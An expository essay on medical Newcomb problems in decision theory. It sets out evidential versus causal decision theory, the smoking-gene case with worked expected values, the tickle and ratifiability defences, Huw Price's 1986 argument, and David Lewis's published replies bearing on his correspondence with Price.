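# David Lewis's Letters to Huw Price on Medical Newcomb Problems

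## The dispute before the letters: medical Newcomb problems up to the early 1980s

Decision theory is the study of what it is rational for a person to do, given her beliefs and desires. Since about 1970 philosophers have disagreed over whether the theory must mention causes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected value. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act expected to cause the best results, ignoring what the act is merely a sign of. The two rules give the same advice in most everyday choices, because an act is usually evidence of a result because it causes that result. They seem to give different advice in a Newcomb problem, a choice in which an act is evidence of a good or bad state that it does not cause.

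David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, taught at Princeton and wrote on almost every area of philosophy (*David Lewis*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Huw Price is an Australian philosopher who works on time, causation and probability. In the 1980s Lewis wrote to Price about Price's argument that EDT gives the right advice in "medical" Newcomb problems, as long as the probabilities are the chooser's own. Price published the argument in 1986 as "Against Causal Decision Theory", and letters from Lewis to Price appear in *Philosophical Letters of David K. Lewis* (2020).

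### From Newcomb's boxes to the smoking gene

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original puzzle, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to take that box alone.

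Whatever the predictor did, she comes out $1,000 ahead by taking both boxes. Yet taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the million is inside. In an example from Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the agent is 95 percent confident of finding the million if she takes one box and 5 percent confident if she takes both. EDT's expected value is then 950,000 for one box and 51,000 for both, so EDT favours taking one box, while CDT favours taking both. Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly on what it was. Philosophers still disagree. The online encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0 percent of professional philosophers took both boxes and 31.2 percent took one.

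In a medical Newcomb problem, a bodily condition takes the place of the predictor in Newcomb's original problem. Suppose that a gene causes a serious disease and also, by a separate route, a liking for smoking, and that smoking itself is harmless. Smokers then get the disease more often than non-smokers. Should someone who believes all this avoid smoking, even if they would enjoy it?

The supposition is false of real cigarettes, but people have believed it. In the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted a story like this to explain away the link between smoking and lung cancer, and the statistician R. A. Fisher argued that it might be true. By the time of Brad Armendt's dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), "Fisher's smoking gene problem" was a stock counterexample to EDT, alongside Newcomb's boxes.

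### The two formulas

Lewis writes V for expected value as EDT calculates it:

V(A) = Σ P(O|A) V(O)

Here A is an act and O ranges over its possible outcomes. P is the agent's credence, or degree of belief expressed as a probability, and P(O|A) is her credence in an outcome given that she does A. V(A) is the sum of the outcomes' values, each multiplied by that credence, so it measures how glad she would be to learn that she was going to do A. In his 1981 essay *Causal decision theory*, reprinted in *Philosophical Papers, Volume II*, Lewis summed up the thought behind EDT: "You make the news, so make the news you like best."

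Lewis's own formula also uses dependency hypotheses, which are full statements of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend on her present acts. He illustrates them with his cat, Bruce. Lewis can brush Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. A dependency hypothesis assigns one of these results to each of the three acts, so there are twenty-seven hypotheses. On some of them Lewis has complete control over the purring. On another, Bruce stays silent whatever Lewis does, so Lewis has no influence over it. Lewis does not know which hypothesis is true, so he divides his credence among them.

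Expected value as CDT calculates it, which Lewis writes as U, is then

U(A) = Σ P(K) V(A&K)

where K ranges over the dependency hypotheses. The agent works out how good the act would be if a given hypothesis were true, weights the answer by her credence in that hypothesis, and adds.

Lewis insists that the weight be P(K), her credence in the hypothesis as she now stands, and not P(K|A), her credence in it given that she does A. Everything turns on this, since by the ordinary rules of probability V can be written with the same ingredients:

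V(A) = Σ P(K|A) V(A&K)

The two theories differ only in that factor. Lewis keeps it unconditional because no agent has any influence over which dependency hypothesis is true. Such a hypothesis already specifies what an agent's acts can affect, in which direction and how far, so his acts cannot change which one is true. An agent might wonder whether a particular bodily condition is within his influence, but Lewis writes that "he cannot rationally doubt that the dependency hypotheses are entirely outside it." An agent who used P(K|A) would credit an option with a good state of affairs that the option is only evidence for. With P(K), the weights are the same for every option, so the options can differ in U only through what they would bring about.

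### The smoking gene in numbers

Let smoking be worth 10 to the agent and let the disease cost her 100. The gene makes the disease certain, and without the gene she cannot get it. The four possible outcomes then have these values:

| | Gene | No gene |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −90 | 10 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 |

Her credence that she has the gene is 0.5. Given that she smokes, it is 0.8; given that she abstains, it is 0.2. EDT uses the conditional credences:

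V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−90) + 0.2 × 10 = −70

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20

So EDT appears to recommend abstaining, and by a wide margin. For CDT there are just two dependency hypotheses to consider. On one, she has the gene and gets the disease whatever she does; on the other, she lacks it and stays healthy whatever she does. Each has a credence of 0.5:

U(smoke) = 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40

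U(abstain) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

CDT recommends smoking by a margin of 10, the value of the cigarette's pleasure, whatever her credence in the gene. The evidential calculation also adds 10 for the pleasure, but it subtracts 60 for the bad news, because smoking raises her credence in a loss of 100 by 0.6.

In Lewis's general case, someone can take or decline a small good worth g, and their choice has no effect on whether a great evil of disvalue e occurs. EDT recommends declining the good whenever taking it raises their credence in the evil by more than g/e. In the example, g/e is 0.1 and the rise is 0.6, so EDT would still recommend declining if the correlation were far weaker.

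### Why both sides cared about medical cases

That last point gave causalists, the defenders of CDT, a reason to argue from cases about genes rather than Newcomb's boxes. In the original puzzle, the reader must imagine a being who can detect in advance whatever will make her choose as she does, and Lewis complained that some philosophers "have refused to learn anything from such a tall story." A medical case requires only a common cause and a modest correlation, which are familiar to everyone. Lewis's examples of the pleasure involved in such cases are eating eggs, smoking and "loafing."

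Opinion is also far less divided about the medical problems. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz contrasts the notorious split over the boxes with the smoking case, where "almost everyone" thinks that advice to abstain is wrong. The abstainer gives up a pleasure only to avoid evidence about a gene, which she has or lacks whether or not she smokes. Lewis compared her to an ostrich and concluded that any theory recommending such a policy "stands refuted."

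In Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist (a defender of EDT) can accept the theory's recommendation to take one box and point out that people who do so tend to leave rich. The same reply is available in the gene case, since abstainers do better on average than smokers on the numbers above, but hardly anyone finds it persuasive there. This difference matters for Lewis's case against EDT because some rival theories also favour taking one box. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT endorses managing the news, but partly for this reason they deny that Newcomb's problem demonstrates it.

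So most evidentialists who discussed the medical cases agreed that the agent should smoke, and tried to show that EDT, properly applied, recommends smoking too. The realism of the example helped them. Newcomb's story stipulates the predictor's success, but a gene has to get people to smoke somehow, and once we ask how, it is no longer obvious that an agent who knows herself reasonably well should have credences of 0.8 and 0.2. Those figures look like statistics about a population, and may not be the right credences for a particular person who is still deciding. By the early 1980s evidentialists had two main ways of arguing that the figures are wrong for her, or that they should not settle her choice.

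### The tickle defence and ratifiability

According to the tickle defence, an agent who already feels the urge to act learns nothing more about the urge's cause by acting. Its best-known champion was Ellery Eells, who developed a version of it in 1981 and 1982. The gene presumably leads people to smoke by making them want to, so an agent who notices this want (the "tickle") has her evidence about the gene before she chooses. Suppose her credence in the gene is 0.8 once she feels the tickle. It stays at 0.8 whether or not she smokes, so V(smoke) is −70 as before, but V(abstain) falls to −80. If she notices no urge and her credence is 0.2, the values are −10 and −20. Smoking is better by 10 in both cases, so EDT gives the same recommendation as CDT, even though its formula doesn't mention causes. Nozick had come close to the point in a 1969 footnote, where he remarked that preferring a way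 of life should be as strong a sign of an inherited tendency as choosing it.

Eells's own version does not depend on a literal twinge. He assumed that the common cause can affect a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, and that she knows what these are. Both assumptions are open to doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Paul Horwich objected that she may know her beliefs and desires but not how they produce her choice, in which case she can still learn something from the choice. Lewis's objection, to which he devoted a page in 1981, concerned agents who do not know their own beliefs and desires. Schwarz adds that EDT itself never required this knowledge, since it directs an agent to choose what is best given her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do so while largely ignorant of them. To meet objections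 like Horwich's, Eells offered a more elaborate version in 1984, in which the agent's credences change as she deliberates.

Richard Jeffrey's defence relies on the decision itself instead of an urge that precedes it. Jeffrey had given EDT its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and his chapter *Decision* describes Newcomb problems as those in which an agent sees her acts as "mere symptoms" of conditions she would promote or prevent if she could. In the early 1980s he proposed that she should look for a ratifiable choice, one that still has the highest V when she calculates with the credences she would have if she had finally decided on it. The proposal separates deciding from doing, since something might always stop her from carrying out her decision. If she has finally decided to smoke, her credence in the gene is 0.8, and actually smoking would not raise it further. Smoking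 then comes out at −70 and abstaining at −80, so her decision is ratifiable. If she has finally decided to abstain, her credence is 0.2. Abstaining is then worth −20 but smoking would be worth −10, so smoking is the only ratifiable choice.

The calculation is the same as in the tickle defence, except that the final decision replaces the urge, so Jeffrey's agent need not have noticed any urge. She does need to make sense of finally deciding one thing and then doing another, and carrying out her decision must give her no further evidence about the gene. Bas van Fraassen described a variant in which it does, because the gene affects whether people who intend to smoke go through with it. Smoking is then still evidence of the gene, even for someone who knows exactly what she has decided. Jeffrey had also added a condition to EDT, because picking the act with the highest V, using her credences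 before she decides, still favours abstaining, which has a V of −20. Price thought that EDT needed neither repair, because a person deliberating freely has no reason to treat her own act as evidence of the gene.

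## Price's argument of 1986: probabilities from the agent's point of view

In *Against causal decision theory* (*Synthese*, 1986), Price agreed with the causalists that the person in the smoking gene case should smoke, but denied that anyone needs a causal theory to get that answer. Eells had also argued for this view. Brad Armendt, who opposed it, credits Eells with the most thorough defence of the claim that CDT is "superfluous" because EDT already gives correct answers wherever a theory of rational choice applies (*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*). Price instead started from a rule about the use of statistics.

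### A statistic and a single case

Price's rule was to "take into account all the relevant evidence available" when making a probabilistic judgement. A doctor who knows only that a patient is sixty can use the death rate for sixty-year-olds. If she also knows that the patient has heart failure, she cannot use that rate, because the patient then belongs to a smaller class with a different death rate.

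Suppose that 1,000 people abstain from smoking and that 200 of them have the gene, which gives the credence of 0.2 used earlier. Of the 1,000, 990 abstain because cigarettes do not appeal to them. The other ten would like to smoke but abstain because they have heard about the gene. The figure for the whole group would be 20 percent whether all ten had the gene or none did, so someone who is thinking of joining the ten learns almost nothing from that figure about whether they have the gene themselves.

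Price thought that the agent in a medical Newcomb problem is in this position. He restated the argument in 1991 with the example of Coco, who suffers from migraine and loves chocolate. In the example, a "pre-migrainous state" causes both the migraine and the eating, and chocolate does not cause migraine. The steps below follow Dohrn's account, in *Egan and Agents*, of the 1986 and 1991 papers, with the smoker in Coco's place.

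1. The probabilities in EDT's formula are the agent's own credences about her own case, given all her relevant evidence.
2. The figures 0.8 and 0.2 describe smokers and abstainers in general, few of whom were thinking about the gene when they chose.
3. She would enjoy smoking, so her only reason to abstain is that abstaining would be good news about the gene.
4. If she abstained for that reason, the reason would explain her abstaining. Nobody would need to suppose that she lacked the gene.
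5. She would therefore belong to a special class of abstainers, and she knows this, so she may not use the general figure of 0.2.
6. She has no figure for the special class, so the correlation gives her no reason to abstain.
7. The pleasure of smoking remains, and EDT recommends smoking.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Price wrote that Coco's deliberation provides "an alternative causal explanation of his decision to decline". Most non-smokers in the story have no taste for cigarettes, partly because they lack the gene. That does not explain why someone who would love a cigarette declines one after a calculation.

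Step 7 works because an abstainer misses the pleasure whatever her reason for abstaining. Similarly, a person who gives up real cigarettes lowers her risk of lung cancer however she came to the decision, so Price's argument does not undermine ordinary health advice.

### The smoking example again

Before she decides, the agent's credence that she has the gene is 0.5. If neither act is evidence about the gene for her, then P(gene|smoke) and P(gene|abstain) are both 0.5 as well:

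V(smoke) = 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40

V(abstain) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

EDT's formula has not changed, but it now gives the same values as CDT. Her credence in the gene need not be 0.5. If it is p whichever act she chooses, smoking is worth 10 − 100p and abstaining is worth −100p, so smoking is always better by 10.

The two credences must be equal or nearly so, but steps 1 to 6 don't quite establish that. They show only that she does not know how common the gene is among abstainers like her. On Dohrn's reading, Price concluded in 1986 that she should therefore ignore the correlation, as she ignores every other unknown feature of her situation. But EDT requires a credence in the gene given each option. If her credence given smoking stays at 0.8, V(smoke) is −70. If x is her credence given that she abstains to avoid the bad news, V(abstain) is −100x, so smoking is better only if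 x is above 0.7. Someone who knew nothing about x might reasonably guess 0.5, and EDT would then favour abstaining.

So besides the agent's ignorance, Price needs the claim that, for someone still deliberating, an act is no evidence about its own causes.

### Ramsey's remark, and the onlooker

In later work Price traced this claim to F. P. Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who pioneered the subjective theory of probability. In "General Propositions and Causality", written in 1929, Ramsey asked what we mean when we say the past is settled and the future is not. Price quotes his answer in *The practical arrow*: whatever we now decide to do is "(for us) irrelevant to any past event". Ramsey added that other people, or we ourselves later, can still read the same decision as a sign of the past. Price (2023), in *Time for Pragmatism*, credits Ramsey with changing the question from what causation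 is to why people come to think and talk in causal terms.

Price made the link explicit in *The Direction of Causation* (1992), subtitled "Ramsey's Ultimate Contingency". He argued there that agents regard their own acts as statistically connected only with the results that they learn to call effects. *Against causal decision theory* already cites the volume of Ramsey's essays that contains the 1929 remark. That volume also contains Ramsey's classic paper on probability and belief, so the citation doesn't settle when Price first saw the connection.

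Price uses an angel from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire* to explain why an onlooker may see things differently from the agent. The angel loves a woman in Berlin and, in Price's version, does not know whether she grew up there. If native Berliners tend to choose a particular kind of doughnut, he can sensibly hope to see her choose one. But it would make no sense for her to choose one in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she had forgotten her childhood, because a choice made for that reason would no longer be correlated with a Berlin childhood in the usual way.

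A friend who watches the agent light a cigarette is in the angel's position. He doesn't know her reasons, so he rightly raises his credence in the gene from 0.5 to 0.8, while hers stays at 0.5. In 1993 Price and Peter Menzies called probabilities like hers "agent probabilities", meaning probabilities assessed from the standpoint of someone deliberating about the act.

If the friend finds out exactly how she reasoned, however, then by the rule of total evidence he should give up the 0.8 too. Their disagreement disappears, since it came only from a difference in information. Ramsey's remark goes further. He allowed an act to be a sign of the past for the agent herself afterwards, when she still knows her reasons. In *The practical arrow*, Price likewise insists that being an agent takes more than information about oneself. He imagines a mind that observes and predicts its own body but never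 chooses, and he denies that it is an agent, however much it learns. If agent probabilities belong to the point of view of someone deciding, they can supply the equal credences that the calculation needs, but the rule about statistics, which a causalist would accept, is no longer enough to support them.

### Compared with Eells and Jeffrey

Price thought his defence better than both the tickle defence and ratifiability. Whereas Eells's agent has to know her own beliefs and desires, Price's has to know only what her reason for abstaining would be. She can hardly miss that reason while she is working it out, even if she has no idea what draws her to cigarettes or whether the attraction counts as an urge.

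Price's defence leaves EDT as Jeffrey stated it in 1965, whereas ratifiability adds a condition to it. Price's agent calculates with the credences she has while she is deciding.

Price also addresses van Fraassen's case, in which the gene affects whether people carry out their decisions. According to Price's 1991 paper, a person facing a genuine choice must suppose that what she does is up to her, and that her decision will depend on her beliefs and desires in the usual way. Someone who expects a gene to interfere between her decision and her act does not suppose this, so she can choose only what to attempt. With this answer, the defence now relies on an assumption about freedom as well as on a rule of statistics.

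### Predictors and the psychopath button

The argument suits cases in which a condition normally affects people's choices through their tastes and hardly anyone acts to avoid bad news. Newcomb's original problem is different because, as Dohrn points out, the people who take one box are not a mixed group like the abstainers. Any of them can be expected to want the good news that goes with taking one box, and the predictor's record comes from predicting people like that. An agent who reasons her way to taking one box has learned nothing that sets her apart from them, so the record still applies to her.

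In a later paper, *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) sides with the causalists in realistic cases and with the one-boxers in the most "supernatural" ones. In his version of the original problem, God offers the boxes, and Satan, who predicts correctly about 99 percent of the time, has filled the opaque one. An evidentialist who accepts Price's treatment can therefore smoke in the medical case and still take one box in the God and Satan case.

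Andy Egan's 2007 example raises a different kind of difficulty. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks it unlikely that he is one, but he also thinks that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose he assigns a value of 20 to a world without psychopaths and −100 to his own death, and his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05. If pressing gave him no evidence about whether he is a psychopath, its expected value would be 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 20 = 14, compared with 0 for not pressing. If pressing raised his credence to 0.9, its expected value would be 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 20 = −88.

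Egan thought it plainly irrational to press, and Dohrn found strong agreement when he informally polled philosophers who had not studied decision theory. According to EDT as people usually understand it, Paul should not press, while according to CDT he should. Dohrn argues that Price's reasoning loses EDT this advantage. On that reasoning, Paul, like the smoker, would be holding back to avoid news about himself, so he too should ignore the correlation and press. If Dohrn is right, Price has made EDT agree with CDT in a case where CDT seems to be wrong.

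### Whether the agent may treat her choice as free

Suppose the agent believes that her smoking is correlated with the gene whatever her reasons are. Price considered a belief of this form in 1991 and denied that it could play a part in deliberation, because the agent must regard the choice as hers to make. Dohrn replies that the belief is compatible with her freedom to choose. The gene may work by making cigarettes enjoyable, which gives her a good reason to smoke. Her decision then depends on her beliefs and desires, as Price requires, and smoking is still a sign of the gene. Dohrn grants Price that if she abstains to avoid evidence of the gene, her abstaining need not be a sign that she lacks it.

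That leaves her with 0.8 for smoking and an unknown credence for abstaining, which was the difficulty with x. Dohrn's own remedy is to stipulate, for the decision only, that the two credences are equal. Suppose a migraine is worth −100 to Coco and chocolate is worth 1. If Coco's credence in a migraine is 0.9 given eating and 0.2 given declining, the expected values are −89 for eating and −20 for declining. Replacing both credences with their average, 0.55, gives −54 and −55, so Coco eats. But Dohrn justifies the replacement by saying that Coco knows the pre-migrainous state is causally independent of the choice, and he admits that this borrows from CDT.

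Price's argument is harder to defend if the statistics come from people who resemble the agent. A clinic might study only people who want to smoke, know about the gene and think the matter through as evidentialists. Suppose it finds the gene in 80 percent of those who go on to smoke and 20 percent of those who abstain, perhaps because the gene affects how much weight people give to distant harms. An agent of this kind then has figures for her own class, so by the rule of total evidence her probability of having the gene is again 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she abstains. Price can still say that nobody who believes this about herself is choosing freely. Yet she has two options and must take one, and it would be odd if she could get no advice from a theory of rational choice. The statistical part of his argument is safe only where the evidence comes from mixed populations, as most evidence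 about genes and habits does.

The assumption of freedom also raises the suspicion that Price's argument tacitly relies on causal beliefs. Suppose two countries have the same rates of smoking and disease, and in both the disease is more common among smokers than non-smokers. In one country smoking causes the disease, and in the other a gene causes both. Price's agent abstains in the first and smokes in the second. The statistics are the same, so her beliefs about causes seem to make the difference, and a causalist can object that she has already used CDT's causal reasoning before applying EDT's formula.

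An evidentialist can answer that EDT leaves causes out of its formula but allows an agent to use any of her beliefs, including those about causes, to arrive at the probabilities. This is a fair defence of EDT but a weak case against CDT, since the agent would still need to distinguish causes from mere signs.

Price's later work offers a more ambitious answer, which does not need causal terms to distinguish the countries. Where the gene is responsible, smokers and non-smokers with the same gene status get the disease equally often, and the gene was there before anyone deliberated. In *The practical arrow* Price says that deliberation breaks an act's correlations with the past because deliberation itself happens before the act. Statistics and the order of events would then be enough to distinguish the countries. Price and Liu ask whether it is rational to do A for the sake of B because A causes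 B, or whether A causes B because it is rational to do A for the sake of B. If the second view is correct, the agent's causal beliefs rest on her treating her act as independent of the past.

David Papineau argues for the opposite order of explanation. In *Can We Reduce Causal Direction to Probabilities?*, he bases the direction of causation on the "fork asymmetry", a pattern in the world in which effects of a common cause are usually correlated with each other, while causes of a common effect usually are not. He then explains agency in terms of this pattern. If he is right, an agent who treats her choice as independent of the gene is relying on a causal fact about her situation, whether or not she thinks of it as one.

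## Lewis's letters to Price in the 1980s

Lewis did much of his philosophy by post. According to the University of Manchester's *The David Lewis papers*, he answered almost every letter he received and kept a copy of almost every one he sent. By his death in 2001, his files held about 16,000 pages of correspondence with about 1,000 philosophers. Beebee and Fisher (2020) selected and edited letters from these files for the two volumes of *Philosophical Letters of David K. Lewis*.

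Beebee (2022) remarks in *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation* that Lewis largely confined detailed discussion of other people's work to his correspondence, so a letter is the likeliest place for a reply to Price. But the editors' public description of the volumes does not mention Price, so it gives no number, dates or contents for any letters to him and does not confirm that the volumes include one. Price did publish some of Lewis's 1982 correspondence as an appendix to a preprint, but it was with another philosopher, Wlodek Rabinowicz.

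Without the text of the letters, we cannot tell what Price had sent, what Lewis granted him or which cases Lewis used. Lewis's side of the dispute has to come from his published answer to the tickle defence, in *Causal decision theory* (1981). That paper appeared five years before Price's, so it shows Lewis's position in 1981, but not whether he repeated that answer to Price, extended it or gave a different one.

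### Lewis's published answer to the tickle defence

Lewis knew the tickle defence well. Brian Skyrms, another causalist, wrote in 1980 that he had heard it independently from Frank Jackson, Richard Jeffrey, Isaac Levi and Lewis. Skyrms thought an evidentialist could push it "very far, but not, I think, far enough."

Lewis concedes even more in a passage that Price quotes, where he accepts that the defence shows that "a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent". But this holds only if being fully rational includes knowing oneself, and Lewis denies that decision theory should in that case apply only to the fully rational. We can also ask what it would be rational for a partly rational person to choose, and whether their own way of deciding leads to the right choice.

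This is a big concession because, taken literally, it covers Newcomb's boxes as well as the smoking gene. It leaves Lewis with no case in which EDT goes wrong for people who know their own beliefs and desires, so his objection has to rest on people who don't.

Such people are common. Someone may not know how much she wants a cigarette until she finds herself lighting one. Or she may be moved by something besides her beliefs and desires, such as habit, when she reaches for the packet. Either way, she learns something about her body from the act that she did not know beforehand. Under EDT, that evidence counts for or against the act, while CDT's recommendation is the same for her as for everyone else.

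### How much a leftover correlation matters

The smoking example shows how well she would have to know herself. The figures here are an illustration and come from neither Lewis nor Price. Let d be the difference that her choice makes to her credence in the gene:

d = P(gene|smoke) − P(gene|abstain)

With the pleasure worth 10 and the disease costing 100, as before,

V(smoke) − V(abstain) = 10 − 100d

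If she has fully noticed her urge before choosing, d is 0 and smoking is better by 10. Once d exceeds 0.1, EDT recommends abstaining, whereas CDT recommends smoking whatever d is.

Suppose now that the gene leads people to smoke only by giving them an urge. Her credence in the gene is 0.8 if she has the urge and 0.2 if she doesn't. She is fairly self-aware, and is 90 percent sure that she has it. If she smoked she would be 95 percent sure, and if she abstained she would be 75 percent sure. Then

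P(gene|smoke) = 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

P(gene|abstain) = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

So d is 0.12. Since V(smoke) is −67 and V(abstain) is −65, according to EDT, she should give up the cigarette. Her credence in the gene before she acts is 0.74, which makes U(smoke) −64 and U(abstain) −74.

With these numbers, EDT advises abstaining whenever her credence in the urge would be more than about 17 percentage points higher if she smoked than if she abstained. This threshold falls as the disease gets worse. If the disease had a disutility of 1,000 instead of 100, a difference of less than two percentage points would be enough. So when the stakes are high, the tickle defence works only for people who know their own wants almost perfectly. Lewis's objection to it is strong, and also applies to people who aren't badly confused.

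### Does the objection reach Price?

Price's agent needs to know only her reason for abstaining, so Lewis's example of someone who cannot tell what she desires does not undermine Price's argument, at least at first.

In 1986 Price had no figure for how common the gene is among people who abstain to avoid bad news about it. Price and Liu supply one in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (2018). People who would otherwise have smoked, and who give it up to lower their probability of cancer, will have the gene as often as smokers do. Their reason "screens off" the correlation, meaning that once we know the reason, their abstaining is no further evidence about the gene. The figure is then 0.8, the same as for smokers, and d is 0.

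In another 1981 paper, Lewis admitted that neither side could use the one-boxers' riches to convince the other in Newcomb's original problem. Price and Liu also conclude that the smoking case has no such standoff. Non-smokers in general are healthier than smokers, but people who abstain for the sake of the odds are no healthier than smokers and miss the pleasure of smoking.

All this assumes that she is right about her reason, and people are often wrong about why they do things. Someone who abstains after doing the calculation may give the calculation the credit when the truth is that she never much cared for cigarettes. Let q be her credence that, if she abstained, the calculation would be what made her do it. If it was, her credence in the gene is 0.8. If a weak taste for cigarettes was responsible, it is 0.2. Keeping the pleasure at 10 for simplicity, the results are:

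| q | P(gene\|abstain) | d | V(smoke) − V(abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.18 | −8 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −50 |

EDT recommends smoking as long as q is above five-sixths, or about 83 percent. So Lewis's objection does apply to Price's argument, but only for people who are unsure of their reasons, a smaller group than those who are unsure of their desires. Someone who was reaching for a cigarette until she worked out that abstaining would be good news has little cause to doubt what changed her mind. Still, a worse disease again raises the threshold. If its disutility were 1,000, she would have to be more than 98 percent sure.

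The person who smokes from habit poses a separate problem, because if her reasons have no effect on what she does, they cannot screen off the correlation. Price answers, as he did to van Fraassen, that such a person does not face a genuine choice. But Lewis's question about partly rational people seems meant to cover exactly this kind of person, so it is not much of an answer to say that she falls outside the theory.

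### Blaming the beliefs and not the rule

When Price took up Lewis's passage in 2011, he began with two points that Paul Horwich had made in defence of EDT in 1985. One concerns cases in which a causalist stipulates that smokers feel no urge and that smoking and cancer simply go together. Horwich replied that such cases are as unrealistic as Newcomb's boxes, so we can't rely on our intuitions about them. This is fair, since causalists turned to medical cases for their realism. But it doesn't help with the woman who is 90 percent sure of her urge, because her case is realistic.

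Horwich also argues that we judge an act relative to the beliefs and desires behind it, and then judge those as well. An act may be correct given a person's beliefs even if those beliefs are irrational. If someone with poor self-knowledge abstains, the evidentialist can therefore blame her beliefs rather than the decision rule. Price similarly says that in the familiar medical cases, a person who treats her choice as evidence about the gene has made a mistake about probabilities, not a mistaken decision.

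This works only if the woman in the example has made a mistake, and she has not. Given what she knows about herself, 0.77 and 0.65 are the right credences. Not fully knowing what one wants is no more a fallacy than not knowing one's blood pressure. If rationality doesn't require self-knowledge, she may be fully rational, and according to EDT she should still abstain. If it does, she is one of Lewis's partly rational people, who need advice as much as anyone.

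Price's better reply, which he presents as an advantage over Horwich's kind of evidentialism, is to treat causal beliefs as expert advice about which credences to use when deciding. He models this on Lewis's own account of chance, on which someone who knows that a coin is fair, and has no special information about the toss, should be 50 percent confident of heads. Similarly, Price suggests, someone who knows that smoking has no influence on the gene already knows that she should not treat her smoking as evidence of the gene while she deliberates. She can therefore set d at 0 without first sorting out her motives, and under EDT she should smoke.

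This meets Lewis's demand directly, since it gives good advice to people who do not understand themselves. But it revives the causalist's complaint that the advice really depends on CDT's reasoning, and the woman in the example must disregard a difference of 0.12 that her evidence supports. Price must explain why evidence that is good for her friend is not good for her while she is deciding.

### Can she treat her own choice as evidence?

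*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) offers part of an explanation. It defends a version of the thesis that a person cannot have a credence about whether she will do something while she is deciding whether to do it. Alan Hájek, who rejects the thesis, named it "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", and its initials give the paper its title. He objects that people usually know more about themselves than onlookers do, so it would be odd if an onlooker could say how likely a person was to smoke and she could not.

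Liu and Price answer with the example of a detective, Marple, who was 75 percent sure before lunch that the butler was guilty. She found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over. A constable who reports that she is 75 percent confident would mislead us, because she knows something he doesn't and has suspended her opinion as a result. They argue that deciding what to do is another case of an opinion under revision.

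They also give a deeper reason, taken from the philosopher Richard Moran. Suppose the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. While he is still deciding, he can answer the second question only by thinking about whether to have toast, as the first question asked him to do, so he can't treat it as a request for a forecast. If the owner asks about tomorrow instead, he can make a prediction from his habits.

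Someone deciding whether to smoke is in the guest's position. She thinks about the pleasure and the disease, not about her record as a smoker. This supports Price's view that an agent and an onlooker differ in more than the information they have.

But it does not remove the leftover correlation. Liu and Price's thesis concerns her credence that she will smoke, whereas EDT's formula uses her credence in the gene given that she smokes and given that she abstains. A woman who regards it as entirely open whether she will smoke can still think that if she lights the cigarette, she probably wants it more than she had realised. Liu and Price allow that people learn about their own minds by deliberating. To reduce d to 0 for her, Price still needs Ramsey's stronger claim about acts and the past.

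## After the letters: Price's later case against Lewis and the replies to it, from 1991

After the 1980s, Price defended Ramsey's claim by building a theory of causation on it. He also came to think that Lewis's own account of chance should have led Lewis to a similar view. His argument about chance does not seem to have come from their correspondence. In 2011 Price wrote that he did not know whether Lewis had seen the difficulty it rests on, and the Lewis letter he quoted there was to Rabinowicz.

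### A theory of causation for agents

On a simple theory, a cause is whatever makes its effect more probable. But a falling barometer needle makes a storm more probable without causing it, because falling air pressure causes both. Philosophers call such a correlation spurious, and the correlation between smoking and the disease in the gene story is spurious too.

Price began working on an alternative in 1991, and he and Menzies set it out in "Causation as a Secondary Quality" in 1993. They kept the simple idea but used agent probabilities. On this view, a cause is something that, by an agent's own assessment, would make the effect more probable if she freely brought it about. If she pushes a barometer's needle down by hand, she has no reason to expect a storm. Price recalls that they blamed the neglect of this option on a tradition, going back to Hume, of treating people as observers and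 overlooking that they also intervene in the world.

In 2023, Price used a cafeteria example to show how the theory distinguishes causes from effects. Dropped plates and messy floors go together. If someone chooses to drop a plate, a mess follows as usual. But if she chooses to make the floor messy, say by throwing down peas and broken china, there is no reason to think a plate fell just before. So dropping plates causes messes, not the other way round. In both cases she intervenes before the event she controls, because people deliberate before they act. Price thinks this is the only reason causes usually come before their effects.

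Price holds that there were causes before there were agents, though his view may seem to imply otherwise. Lewis likewise explained chance by its role in guiding credence, but thought that there were chances long before any creature had credences.

Nancy Cartwright's argument of 1979 is harder to answer. Pushing a barometer's needle is a useless way to control the weather, whatever anyone believes about it, and she concluded that only causal laws could explain why. Price replies that we need only remove the correlations that an agent's own deliberation would break, without adding any laws. This is plausible for the barometer, but it assumes that we already know which correlations deliberation breaks. The woman who was 90 percent sure of her urge to smoke was left with a correlation of 0.12, and Price's theory helps her only if deliberation would break that correlation.

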